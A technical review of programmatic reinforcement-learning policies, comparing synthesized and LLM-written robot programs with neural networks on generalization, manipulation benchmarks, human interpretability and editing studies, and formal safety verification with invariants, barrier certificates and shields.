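The cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs on all three tracks, while those trained on G-Track-1 were slower. But only 13 of the 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 learned to complete a lap there, and only 4 of 15 did on Aalborg, so the Aalborg result rests on a small sample. The failures mainly waste computing time, because a designer can discard them before testing on a new track.

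Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search had made them faster on the old ones. If so, generalization results from the lost speed rather than making up for it, and a designer can get a similar tradeoff from a network by changing one number in the reward.

The original networks for Karel either took the whole grid as input or had a memory that made them hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the same sensor readings as the programs, plus the network's own last action. The last action matters because the squares around Karel can look the same whether it is going up a staircase or down. With only these inputs, a network can learn a rule such as "follow the right wall", which works in a maze of any size.

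This network scored 1 on four of five tasks and kept that score on 100-by-100 grids. LEAPS matched it on two of them, stairs and the maze. LEAPS's score for adding second markers fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on the large grid, and its score for marking the corners was 0.45 on both grid sizes. Neither method transferred to the large grid on the fifth task, collecting markers, where the network's score fell from 0.59 to 0.04 and LEAPS's from 0.45 to 0.

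LEAPS is a weak test of what programs can do, though, since hill climbing on program text solved all of these tasks on the small grids. The experiment shows that a network can generalize as well as LEAPS's programs, but not that it can match the best programs. It also suggests that the generalization is partly due to the design of Karel's language, whose few local sensors exclude most of the information that could mislead a policy.

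The parking results are less clear. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with Inala and colleagues' method and 15 networks, and tried each from 100 starting positions:

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
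| Policies that solved all 100 tighter starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

A single training run gives about the same chance of leaving a tighter space with either kind of policy, but state machines are the better choice for someone who can train many policies and keep the best. The two successful machines also show that the language can express a policy that solves all 100 tests, so the other 28 runs failed because the search did not find one.

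### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues think programs may have a larger advantage on tasks requiring data structures that neural networks struggle to learn, such as stacks and queues. A program adds and removes items at the same end of a stack, but adds them to the back of a queue and removes them from the front.

Their example is finding the shortest route through a large grid with few walls, when the agent can sense only the squares next to it. There is often no wall to follow, so the agent has to remember where it has been. Breadth-first search does this with a queue that starts with the agent's first square. It repeatedly takes out the square at the front and adds that square's free neighbors at the back, skipping any it has seen before. It therefore reaches squares in order of their distance in steps from the start, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest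 one. The same few lines of code work on a map of any size because the queue grows with the map.

Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, in which a language model proposes changes to a population of programs. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, which scored 1 on both the 20-by-20 training maps and 100-by-100 maps. Networks with recurrent memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

The result comes from one run of FunSearch, and the language model had almost certainly seen breadth-first search in its training data. The program also assumes that the agent can jump between squares. Consecutive squares in the queue may lie on opposite sides of the start, so a physical robot would have to keep driving back and forth. Depth-first search, which uses a stack, suits a robot better because it backs up one square at a time. But to find a shortest route, it has to start over with a longer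 distance limit each time it fails.

### Programs for two-handed manipulation

Ruan and colleagues, in November 2026, compared programs with trained policies on much harder tasks. Their method, PyRUA-Dex, has coding agents develop a Python program for each task without any demonstrations. The Bench2Dex benchmark has 26 simulated tasks for two arms with multi-fingered hands, such as packing a shoebox, pouring wine and playing a melody on a piano. The best trained policy, ME-Dex 1.5, learned from people's demonstrations by remote control. The table shows success rates in percent, with 1,300 episodes for each kind of layout:

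| Layouts | Programs | ME-Dex 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 65.3 |
| Changes that don't affect the right action | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Changes that do affect it | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Both kinds of change | 61.5 | 56.1 |
| Average | 60.6 | 58.6 |

The trained policy is better on the standard layouts, and the programs are ahead only because they lose almost nothing when the layout changes. Ruan and colleagues say the programs hold up because they measure the scene in each episode and calculate their movements from the measurements. But the agents also tested the programs on hundreds of randomized layouts during development, while the trained policies learned from about 1,300 demonstrations in all. A network trained by reinforcement learning on the same randomized layouts might be just as robust, but the experiment doesn't include one.

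Successful programs also take more steps than ME-Dex 1.5. An expert's demonstration is about 86 percent as long as a successful program's run and about 98 percent as long as ME-Dex 1.5's.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The programs beat each task's best trained policy on 15 of the 26 tasks and trail it on the other 11. They play the piano melody correctly in 99.5 percent of episodes, compared with 32 percent for the best trained policy. On three other tasks, the programs almost never succeed.

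On a second benchmark, DexJoCo, the programs did better than every trained policy on all 11 tasks. With full randomization they succeeded in 81 percent of episodes, compared with 40.3 percent for the strongest trained policy.

### Repairing the weakest stage

Each task consists of several stages, such as grasping a screwdriver and putting it in a box. Ruan and colleagues write the success rate as a product:

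```
success rate  =  s · r₁ · r₂ · … · r_K
```

Here r₁ is the share of layouts on which the program completes stage 1, r₂ is the share of those on which it also completes stage 2, and so on. Among runs that complete every stage, s is the share that also meet the task's final conditions within the step limit. If s is 1 and each of five stages has a rate of 80 percent, the program succeeds in 33 percent of episodes (0.8⁵). The formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each rate counts only the layouts on which the program completed all earlier stages.

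Multiplying the stages' success rates shows which stage to improve first. If four stages each succeed 95 percent of the time and a fifth succeeds 50 percent of the time, the overall success rate is 41 percent. Raising the fifth stage's rate by 5 points brings the overall rate to 45 percent, while raising one of the others by 5 points brings it to only 43 percent.

Development has two phases:

1. *Exploration.* Eight agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, work on the task in parallel, each with its own layouts. They can return the simulator to an earlier moment and retry a stage, and they share what they learn. Another agent then turns their successful attempts into one program.
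2. *Refinement.* A single agent runs the program on many new layouts, finds the stage with the lowest rate, and repairs it. It can use up to 1,500 layouts. The new version replaces the old one only if it does no worse on 32 layouts that no agent has seen.

After exploration, the programs succeeded in 44.6 percent of test episodes, and refinement raised this to 60.6 percent. Both versions use the same language and primitives, so at least 16 points of the earlier programs' shortfall came from the search failing to find better programs in that language.

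Ruan and colleagues examined runs that failed after exploration and found that in 68 percent of them, the program had stopped with at least 30 percent of its steps unused, often because one stage had failed and every later stage then ended immediately. The finished programs can call a failed stage again while steps remain.

One task is to put two screwdrivers in a box, hit a wooden block with a hammer and put the hammer back. After exploration, the program hit the block on only 4 of 32 layouts and never returned the hammer. After refinement, it hit the block on 17 layouts and returned the hammer on 15. That program has 2,241 lines in 22 files, making it far longer than the game controllers or racing programs described earlier.

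### Development cost, contact and hardware

Exploring a task took a median of 427 million tokens, and refining it took another 214 million. The total for all 26 tasks was at least 18.3 billion, since the refinement counts are missing for three of them. The finished programs use no tokens, but they run a neural network, SAM 3, to find objects in the camera images.

An online agent built on the same model matches the programs' success only when allowed ten times the benchmark's step limit, and it then uses 33.7 million tokens per episode. At that rate, it takes about 19 episodes for a typical program to save as many tokens as were used to develop it. A robot that repeats one task all day would reach that point quickly, but one that rarely repeats a task might never reach it.

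The programs do worst when a hand has to control force or slipping continuously. They succeeded in 2.5 percent of episodes on a frying-pan task and in none on pouring from hand to hand or assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Trained policies do better on all three tasks with the same cameras, joint readings and touch sensors, so the difference can't come from the sensors alone.

The programs move the hands by setting target positions and checking thresholds. They detect contact mainly from joint lag, because a finger that presses on an object falls behind its commanded position. This suggests that much of the performance loss comes from these primitives, but the agents may also have missed a program that would work. Ruan and colleagues propose letting programs call learned controllers for these phases, which would again leave part of the policy unreadable.

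They also ran finished programs on two real arms with 22-joint hands, which stacked cubes, wrote with a brush and played the piano. But they don't report success rates over repeated trials on the hardware. They tested six tasks in a simulation calibrated to this robot, where the programs completed 168 of 192 layouts.

In one of these tasks, a program for playing "Ode to Joy" completed all 32 layouts, but after an update to the simulation it completed none. After another round of refinement, it completed 31. A frozen program can therefore depend on physical details that a simulation may get wrong, which is why real trials matter.

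### Programs fixed in advance and agents that keep deciding

Ruan and colleagues conclude that a frozen program is better than the same model acting online. At the benchmark's step limit, their programs succeeded in 61.5 percent of episodes with both kinds of layout change, compared with 25.6 percent for the online agent.

Two months earlier, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* had found the opposite with its system, URAI. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 episodes, five for each of five tasks. The models succeeded in 56 percent of episodes when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the previous one, and in 24 percent when they had to write a complete program in advance with the same tools. Half of the difference comes from one task, swapping two blocks and pressing a button after each move. Without that task, the models succeeded in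 19 of 40 episodes when choosing tools one at a time and in 11 of 40 when writing complete programs.

A person who used the tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, so the tools weren't the main obstacle. But the person also chose what to do next after each step, so this doesn't show how well a program fixed in advance could do. Writing programs didn't save tokens either. GPT-6 Astra used about as many as it did online, and Claude Opus 5.5 used nearly twice as many.

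The two experiments differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| | URAI | PyRUA-Dex |
|---|---|---|
| Development before the test | Looking at the scene and checking planned motions, without moving the robot | Hundreds of simulated layouts, with resets |
| Changes after a failure | None | Repeated repairs to the weakest stage |
| What each program is for | One episode | Every layout of a task |
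| Finding objects during the run | New images and depth readings, but no model to recognize objects | SAM 3 |
| Tasks | Five tasks with simple grippers | 26 tasks with multi-fingered hands |
| Online agent's tools | The same as the program's | Different from the program's |

URAI's programs had to work the first time. If a block ended up in the wrong place, the program could respond only if the model had anticipated this and found a way to detect it without object recognition. The online agent could instead look at a new image and decide what to do. PyRUA-Dex's programs had failed in such ways many times during development, and they can locate an object again after a failed grasp.

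Refinement explains only part of the difference, because PyRUA-Dex's programs did better than the online agent even after exploration alone. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Learning to grasp with a 22-joint hand takes many attempts, and a program can reuse what was learned in every later episode. The online agent has to fit its attempts into the step limit, and its success rate rose to 61.5 percent when it had ten times as many steps. URAI's tools already handle grasping, so practice may help less there and reacting to results may help more.

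URAI's comparison isolates the effect of deciding during the task better than PyRUA-Dex's does, because both of its conditions use the same models and tools. However, it provides little evidence about programs that have been tested extensively. PyRUA-Dex shows what such programs can achieve, but it compares them with an online agent from another group, SenseNova, so the difference in success also reflects different tools.

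Results that Bagherieh and colleagues also published in November 2026 suggest that well-tested programs and strong online agents can perform about equally. On one set of seven tasks, their online agent succeeded in all 700 episodes without any practice, and a program refined through repeated trials succeeded in 96.3 percent. On two household tasks, refined programs succeeded every time and the agent succeeded in 96 percent of episodes, but programs written by people succeeded in only 54 percent. These comparisons involve different models, and the refined program in the first set calls a trained neural policy to move the robot.

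Practice also helps online agents. Bagherieh and colleagues tested one on the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, the benchmark that URAI's five tasks come from. The agent practiced each task for up to 48 episodes and could save notes and code for later. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4 to 84.1 percent, although the researchers repeated the practice five times per task and tested only the most successful run. When the agent could save only code, it still reached 81 percent. The model still decided when to use that code, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the code would work on its own.

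Calling the model during a task slows the robot. In trials on a real arm, Bagherieh and colleagues' agent succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, but successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, 211 of them spent waiting for the model. The agent also can't change a movement already under way, even if an object starts to slip. A frozen program can check its sensors throughout the movement if someone has written the check.

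## Whether people can read and edit policy programs

Papers on programmatic policies often print a short program and call it readable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, criticize this habit and suggest a reason for it. A proper test needs participants who understand both programming and the robot's task, which makes it slow and expensive. It also has to give them something to do, and there are at least four possibilities:

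- *Predicting.* Given the policy and a state, participants work out the next action. This tests simulatability.
- *Explaining.* Participants describe the policy well enough that someone who can't see the program knows how the robot will behave.
- *Finding a fault.* Participants see a robot misbehave and look for the part of the program responsible.
- *Changing.* Participants make a requested change without altering behavior that should stay the same.

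Being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for the mountain car, which has to rock its way up a hill. The policy computes three values and picks the action with the largest:

```
left   =   0.969·position − 30.830·velocity + 0.575
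coast  =  −0.205·position + 22.592·velocity − 0.630
right  =  −0.763·position +  8.237·velocity + 0.054
```

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, and rolling left at 0.03, so its velocity is −0.03. The values are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, and the policy pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can predict every action this way, but could do so all day without noticing the strategy. It becomes visible after subtracting the "right" line from the "left" line, which shows that left wins if

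```
velocity  <  0.044·position + 0.013
```

Near the bottom, the policy therefore pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009, and otherwise almost always pushes right. So it mostly pushes in the direction of travel, which makes the car swing higher.

### Computing time and file size

Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability without human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. The two efforts can differ a lot for a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the half-cheetah has 4,878 conditions, but in a balanced tree of that size, a person would check only about 13 of them to reach an action.

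Before measuring, Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each policy into plain Python with every multiplication written out, as in the mountain car example. Otherwise a neural network could look short because a library does all its arithmetic in one call. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same values even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

They then distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose conditions are weighted sums, and small networks. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by computing time, but when it was measured by size, some networks were more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters. A network gave the best tradeoff between reward and readability in LunarLander and a tree did in Pong, so no kind of policy was best across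 tasks. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the policy receives 180 numbers as input.

Kohler and colleagues consider their method validated partly because it agrees with user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models made of equations. But at least two of the studies they cite concern classifiers, one for predicting what proteins do, and nobody read the 40,000 policies. The agreement suggests that the measures rank broad kinds of policy sensibly, but it doesn't show that a person will find one tree easier to understand than another because it uses fewer bytes.

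Both measures also ignore what the words in a program mean. Replacing "velocity" with "s[1]" doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the file smaller, so the program would count as slightly more readable. Adding a comment to explain a threshold would make it count as less readable. Loops cause a different problem. The Karel program that marks all 64 squares has only six lines, but it would be much longer when unfolded, and the unfolded length could change with the situation. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that handling such loops would need further work.

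### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of people to test explanation. Their score, called LINT, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the program and a description of its language, and writes an explanation in everyday words. The prompt allows numbers but forbids programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new one.
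3. A further copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, tries five times to write a program that behaves as described.
4. The score is the similarity in behavior between the original and the best of the five attempts.

Without the ban on line-by-line descriptions, the explainer could dictate any program, even a neural network with all its weights, and the copy would be perfect.

Bashir and colleagues first tried the method on ten ordinary C programs and on programs for the same problems that had won a contest for deliberately unreadable code. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every unreadable one scored 0. This is an easy test, though. One of the programs computes factorials, and a language model can write such a program from the description "this computes factorials" alone.

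The more relevant test used 20 synthesized policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, build structures and train units to fight. Bashir and colleagues made the policies harder to read by adding lines that have no effect on behavior. The table gives the share of game states in which the original and the rebuilt program chose the same action, and the share of opponents against whom they got the same result:

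| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another of the 20 policies, picked at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The random policy agrees with the original so often because all 20 came from the same search on the same map. When GPT-4 explained and rebuilt a program with 23 useless lines, the result matched the original no better than another policy picked at random. GPT-4 did better with ten policies that people had written in Java. Its rebuilt versions chose the same action as the originals in 98 percent of states, and in 85 percent after Bashir and colleagues added 71 useless lines. These policies came from a public collection, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

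The score therefore falls as clutter increases. Nobody knows what score a program needs for a person to understand it, because the experiment had no human readers. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard, and point out that a language model may know much more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. They also tested only one way of making the policy code hard to read. Misleading variable names might confuse people and language models to very different degrees.

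One of the paper's examples shows that a program rebuilt from a flawed explanation can still match the original's behavior. The original policy has ten lines and gives top priority to training workers, because that instruction sits in an inner loop. GPT-4's explanation leaves out this priority, and the rebuilt program has the instruction in the ordinary loop. By the paper's measures, the two programs behave identically, because early in the game the player lacks the resources to train or build anything that would compete with workers. In a game that started with more buildings, the two might well play differently, and someone who had read only the explanation wouldn't expect the difference.

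### People predicting the next action

In several experiments, people have predicted what a policy will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced three CartPole policies by hand: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. They worked through five states for each policy and then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The tree and the list got significantly higher ratings than the network and took significantly less time to trace.

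The network in this comparison was simplified, with its weights reduced to two values to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it. The paper evaluates ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, so a participant who quickly followed the wrong branch of the tree would still have counted in its favor.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports how accurately participants predicted the acceleration and lane changes of driving policies, with three tries for each form of policy. They predicted a tree-shaped policy more accurately than a network. They were also faster with the tree, whether it was shown as a diagram or a written paragraph, and they rated both forms as more interpretable than the network.

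Comparing readable forms of a policy with one another reveals more than comparing them with a neural network, which hardly anyone can work through by hand. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people recruited online predicted an agent's decisions from an explanation in one of four forms: a tree, a program, a basic text or a modified text. People who saw the tree scored 1.1 points higher than those who saw the basic text and 1.3 points higher than those who saw the modified text. Participants rated the program lowest for ease of use. Those with little experience of computer science made better predictions with the modified text than with the tree or the program, so source code may be the wrong form of a policy to give a technician who doesn't write code.

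Other studies set easier tasks or lack a comparison:

- In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), participants read a short logic program that approximates part of a neural policy and choose between two steering angles. The wrong angle always points the other way, so they only need to tell left from right. The paper calls this a minimal experiment and recommends more rigorous ones.
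- For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts said which of four kinds of Pong policy they found most interpretable. The instructions told them that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so their answers are closer to first impressions than to a test of understanding.
- For *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants infer the actions of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The study records accuracy, response time and trust, but it includes only the tree, so it can't show whether another form would be easier to follow.

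### People changing a policy

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit a policy and then work with it. Each of the 50 participants played a version of Overcooked with a computer partner. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible.

The computer's policy was a decision tree. To keep it readable, Paleja and colleagues based its conditions on simple facts, such as what each cook is holding, and used actions that take several steps, such as "get an onion". Small trees were hard to train, so they trained larger ones and then removed the branches that could never run. The leaves still contain action probabilities, because trees that always chose the same action in a given situation performed worse. A reader can see which actions are likely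 but can't always tell which one comes next.

Some participants could look at the tree after each game and change it in a graphical editor, some could only look at it, and others had a neural network as their teammate. Teams that could edit the tree did better than teams that could only read it. But teams with a neural network did better overall, probably because networks are easier to train and so were better teammates from the start.

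All the teams did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together. In a kitchen designed to reward cooperation, two hand-written policies that passed ingredients to each other scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. None of the learned policies reliably led people to the better strategy, even when people could rewrite their partner's policy.

The study tests editing directly, but it measures the result by the team's score, which also depends on how well the person plays and how good the tree was at the start. The score doesn't show whether an edit had the effect the participant intended or accidentally changed something else. A more recent Overcooked study, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), had 20 volunteers play alongside a tree derived from a language model's reasoning. It was meant to evaluate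 the tree as a teammate, not to test whether people could read or change it.

Editing also depends on how a program is organized. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) compare the effort of modifying behavior trees with that of modifying fault-tolerant state machines. They conclude that the modularity of trees reduces the effort, which fits the earlier example of adding a recharging behavior. They check their analysis on a simulated robot that fetches items. The robot completing its task doesn't show how long programmers take to make a change or how many mistakes they make, which is what would matter to a company choosing between the two.

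None of these experiments had people look for a fault in a policy, or read or edit a long robot program written by a language model, although such programs are now among the most capable programmatic policies.

### From one condition to 22 files

Published policy programs differ enormously in length:

| Policy | Task | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *DiPRL* | Balancing a pole | 1 condition with 5 numbers |
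| Kohler and colleagues | Mountain car | 3 formulas with 9 numbers |
| *Scheduling That Speaks* | Factory schedule | 2 conditions with 12 numbers |
| Bashir and colleagues | Strategy game | 10 lines |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Flappy Bird | About 70 lines |
| Bastani and colleagues | Atari Pong | 384 conditions |
| Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 4,878 conditions |
| Ruan and colleagues | Screwdrivers, hammer and box | 2,241 lines in 22 files |

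Most of the evidence that people can follow a policy comes from small examples like those at the top of the table. Extending it to the larger programs in the bottom rows would be risky, especially since GPT-4 could no longer follow a short MicroRTS program after 23 lines were added.

Length isn't everything, however. The half-cheetah tree consists of thousands of conditions of the same form, with nothing to tell a reader where to look. Ruan and colleagues' programs have one function for each stage of a task. A simplified version of their template looks like this:

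```
grasp:
    tool = locate("screwdriver")
    move right hand to the tool's grasp point
    close right hand
    if not holding(right hand):   report failure, "not held"
    report success, "held"
```

Each run also produces a log with entries such as "grasp: not held" and "place: nothing held". Someone who wants to know why a screwdriver is still on the table can start with the grasping function and ignore most of the other lines. An experiment on finding faults might show that this program is easier to work with than a much shorter one without stages or a log.

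The names in the template help too, but they can suggest more than the code does. "Locate" calls the neural network SAM 3, so reading the line won't show whether it will find a transparent screwdriver handle. "Holding" combines touch readings from the fingertips with a check of how far the hand has closed compared with how far it closes when empty. With a thin object, the two distances might be almost equal. To predict what "if not holding" will do, a reader has to know how the library decides whether the hand is holding something.

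Some names are wrong. For example, the variable "vel" in Bosio and colleagues' cheetah program contains positions. Even a good name can leave the choice of value unexplained. Ahmed and colleagues' Pong controller has a constant called "lead_ticks", set to 5, and the name makes it clear that the controller looks five time steps ahead. But the program doesn't explain why the value is 5 instead of 4 or 6, so an editor has to try other values to find out.

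Fitted numbers are even harder to edit. In the factory program from *Scheduling That Speaks*, AM is the share of machines that are available. Suppose a manager wants the factory to rely less on its "most work remaining" rule when many machines are available. The obvious edit is to lower AM's coefficient in the top condition from −0.84 to −1.84. If all five measures are 0.5, the sum drops from 0.235 to −0.265, so the rule no longer applies, as intended.

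The program then evaluates its other condition, where the sum is 0.015. Because this is just above zero, the factory now starts with the job that has the fewest operations left. If the sum had been slightly below zero, the factory would have started with the shortest operation instead, and the manager asked for neither. To know what the edit does, they have to recalculate the other condition for every situation they care about, even though the program has only two conditions and all its inputs have meaningful names.

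### Leaving the reading to a language model

People arguably have less need to read and edit policy programs themselves now that language models can explain a long program to its owner and make the changes they ask for. When Ruan and colleagues' agents repaired their own programs stage by stage, success rates rose on 20 of 26 tasks. When the agents programmed a real robot to play the piano, new pieces typically took only another 30 minutes to an hour of work, because the agents could reuse what they had learned from earlier pieces.

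Each of these edits had to produce a version that did at least as well as the old one on unseen simulated layouts. Ahmed and colleagues' system had no such check, and its Atari scores often fell after a revision. So language models can improve a policy if a simulator catches their mistakes. These results don't show that the program's owner understood the change, or that the simulator would have caught a change in behavior that nobody thought to test.

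GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably do better on Bashir and colleagues' padded programs. But a better model can also write a more convincing explanation when it is wrong, and a reader who can't follow the code is unlikely to notice the error.

An experiment could test this argument. One group would get a long policy program, a second would get the program and a language model that answers questions about it, and a third would get only the model's answers. All participants would predict what the robot does in situations where a plausible misreading of the code leads to the wrong answer. They would then look for a planted fault, such as an altered threshold inside "holding". Finally, they would make a change, such as having the robot put the hammer away before the screwdrivers, and the experimenters would test whether the edited program does this and otherwise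 behaves as it should.

A fourth group should get a neural policy and a language model that has studied recordings of its behavior. If these participants predicted the robot's actions just as well, useful explanations wouldn't require the policy to be code. The experimenters could also insert a few false statements into the language model's answers, then measure how often participants who have the program check the relevant line and whether checking helps them spot the error.

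## Proving properties of synthesized policies

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the specification, from verification, which has to cover every run. A thousand simulated runs without an accident don't verify a policy, because the next run could still end in one. A typical safety specification for a robot names a set of start states and a set of unsafe states, and the plant model describes where each action can lead. Verification must prove that the program, acting in the plant model from any start state, never reaches an unsafe state, however long the robot runs and under any disturbance the model allows.

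A robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so a tool can't check the states one by one, as model checkers do for behavior trees. It also can't follow a run forever. Most proofs avoid both problems by finding a set of safe states that the robot can't leave.

### A set with no way out

An inductive invariant is a set φ of states that meets three conditions:

```
start       every start state is in φ
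safety      no unsafe state is in φ
induction   from every state in φ, every next state that the plant model allows is also in φ
```

The robot starts in φ, and by the induction condition each step keeps it there. The tool therefore only has to check a single step to prove that the robot stays in φ for any number of steps.

Suppose a robot is crossing a narrow bridge, and x is its distance in meters from the center line. The robot starts with x at most 0.5 and falls off if x exceeds 1.

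```
plant       x' = 1.1·x + u + w,   with |w| at most 0.2
program     u  = −0.6·x
together    x' = 0.5·x + w
```

Here x' is the position one step later, u is the steering correction and w is the wind. Without correction, the robot's distance from the center would grow by 10 percent per step even in still air.

The set |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant. It contains all the start states and none of the unsafe ones. From anywhere in the set, |0.5·x| is at most 0.5 and the wind adds at most 0.2, so after one step the robot is at most 0.7 meters from the center, which is still inside the set.

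A weaker program, u = −0.2·x, gives x' = 0.9·x + w. At x = 1, a gust can push the robot to 1.1, so |x| ≤ 1 is no longer invariant. No other set will work, because this robot can fall. If it starts at 0.5 and the wind keeps blowing at full strength in the positive direction, its next positions are 0.65, 0.79, 0.91 and 1.02. A simulator with random wind might never produce four such gusts in a row.

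### Barrier certificates

With more variables, a suitable set is hard to guess. A barrier certificate describes it with a function E, where φ consists of the states in which E is zero or negative. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use these conditions:

```
E(s) > 0               for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0               for every start state s
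E(s') − E(s) ≤ 0       for every possible step from a state s to a next state s'
```

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the robot can't reach a state where E is positive.

On the bridge without wind, E(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions, since a step changes it by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x². With wind, it fails the last condition, because a gust can move the robot from 0 to 0.2, which raises E from −1 to −0.96. The robot is far from the edge, and |x| ≤ 1 is still an invariant. Showing that E can't become positive once it is at or below zero would be enough to prove safety.

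But the stricter condition makes the search easier. If two functions meet all three conditions, so does their average, and efficient solvers exist for problems with this property. The user chooses a maximum degree, such as 4, and the solver looks for the coefficients of a polynomial of at most that degree. To show that an expression is never negative, the solver tries to write it as a sum of squares, as one can do with 0.75x². If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, and the solver might prove it with a higher degree.

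### Using the proof as a shield

The invariant can also protect an unverified neural policy. Before each step, a shield uses the plant model to work out which states the network's action could lead to. If all of them are in φ, the robot performs that action. Otherwise, it performs the program's action.

Suppose the robot on the bridge is at x = 0.8 and its network proposes u = +0.1. Without wind, that action would move the robot to 0.98, but a gust could carry it to 1.18. The shield therefore uses the program's action, −0.48, which moves the robot to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. At x = 0.8 the shield accepts any action between −1.68 and −0.08, which still leaves a wide range for the network.

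The network can be of any size and can change while the robot runs, because the safety proof depends only on the program, the invariant and the plant model. A larger invariant gives the network more freedom. At x = 0.5, for example, a shield based on |x| ≤ 1 accepts actions between −1.35 and 0.25. The set |x| ≤ 0.5 is also invariant under the program, but a shield based on it accepts only actions between −0.85 and −0.25 at the same state.

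### Splitting the start states

Zhu and colleagues begin with a trained network and look for a program that imitates it and can be proved safe:

1. Pick a start state that no proof covers yet, and begin with the full set of start states.
2. Fit a linear formula to the network's actions by random search, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. For a balancing pendulum, the result was −12.05·angle − 5.87·(angular velocity).
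3. Look for a barrier certificate for this formula.
4. If there is none, shrink the set of start states to a smaller region around the chosen one and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, store the formula with its invariant. If an SMT solver finds a start state outside all the stored invariants, return to step 1 with that state.

The finished program is a chain of conditions that uses the first formula if the state is in the first invariant, the second formula if it is in the second, and so on. For an oscillator with two variables, the first invariant left out the start state (2.249, 2), and a second formula covered the remaining start states. Zhu and colleagues call such a state a counterexample, although the robot may be safe there and only the proof is missing. The procedure may never finish, because the regions can keep shrinking.

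They tested the method on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables. It found a verified program for each, in between 41 seconds and 20 minutes. They then simulated each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. On seven of the simpler systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. On the other eight, the unshielded network failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows six of those eight:

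| System | Variables | Formulas | Synthesis time | Failures without shield | Interventions | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s | 182 | 185 | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 185 s | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
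| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

Even for the oscillator, the shield intervened in only about 2 percent of 5 million decisions, and 74 percent of those interventions stopped an action that was actually unsafe. In the platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so avoiding one accident could take several interventions. The shield added 2 to 10 percent to the running time of most systems and 21 percent to the oscillator's.

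On all 15 systems, the programs alone took longer to settle, which is a reason to keep the network, but keeping it leaves the robot's normal behavior unreadable. The programs aren't easy to read either. The pendulum's three formulas have only two numbers each, but the conditions that choose among them are polynomials with 13 coefficients. A solver can handle them, but few people could tell which formula applies in a given state without a calculator.

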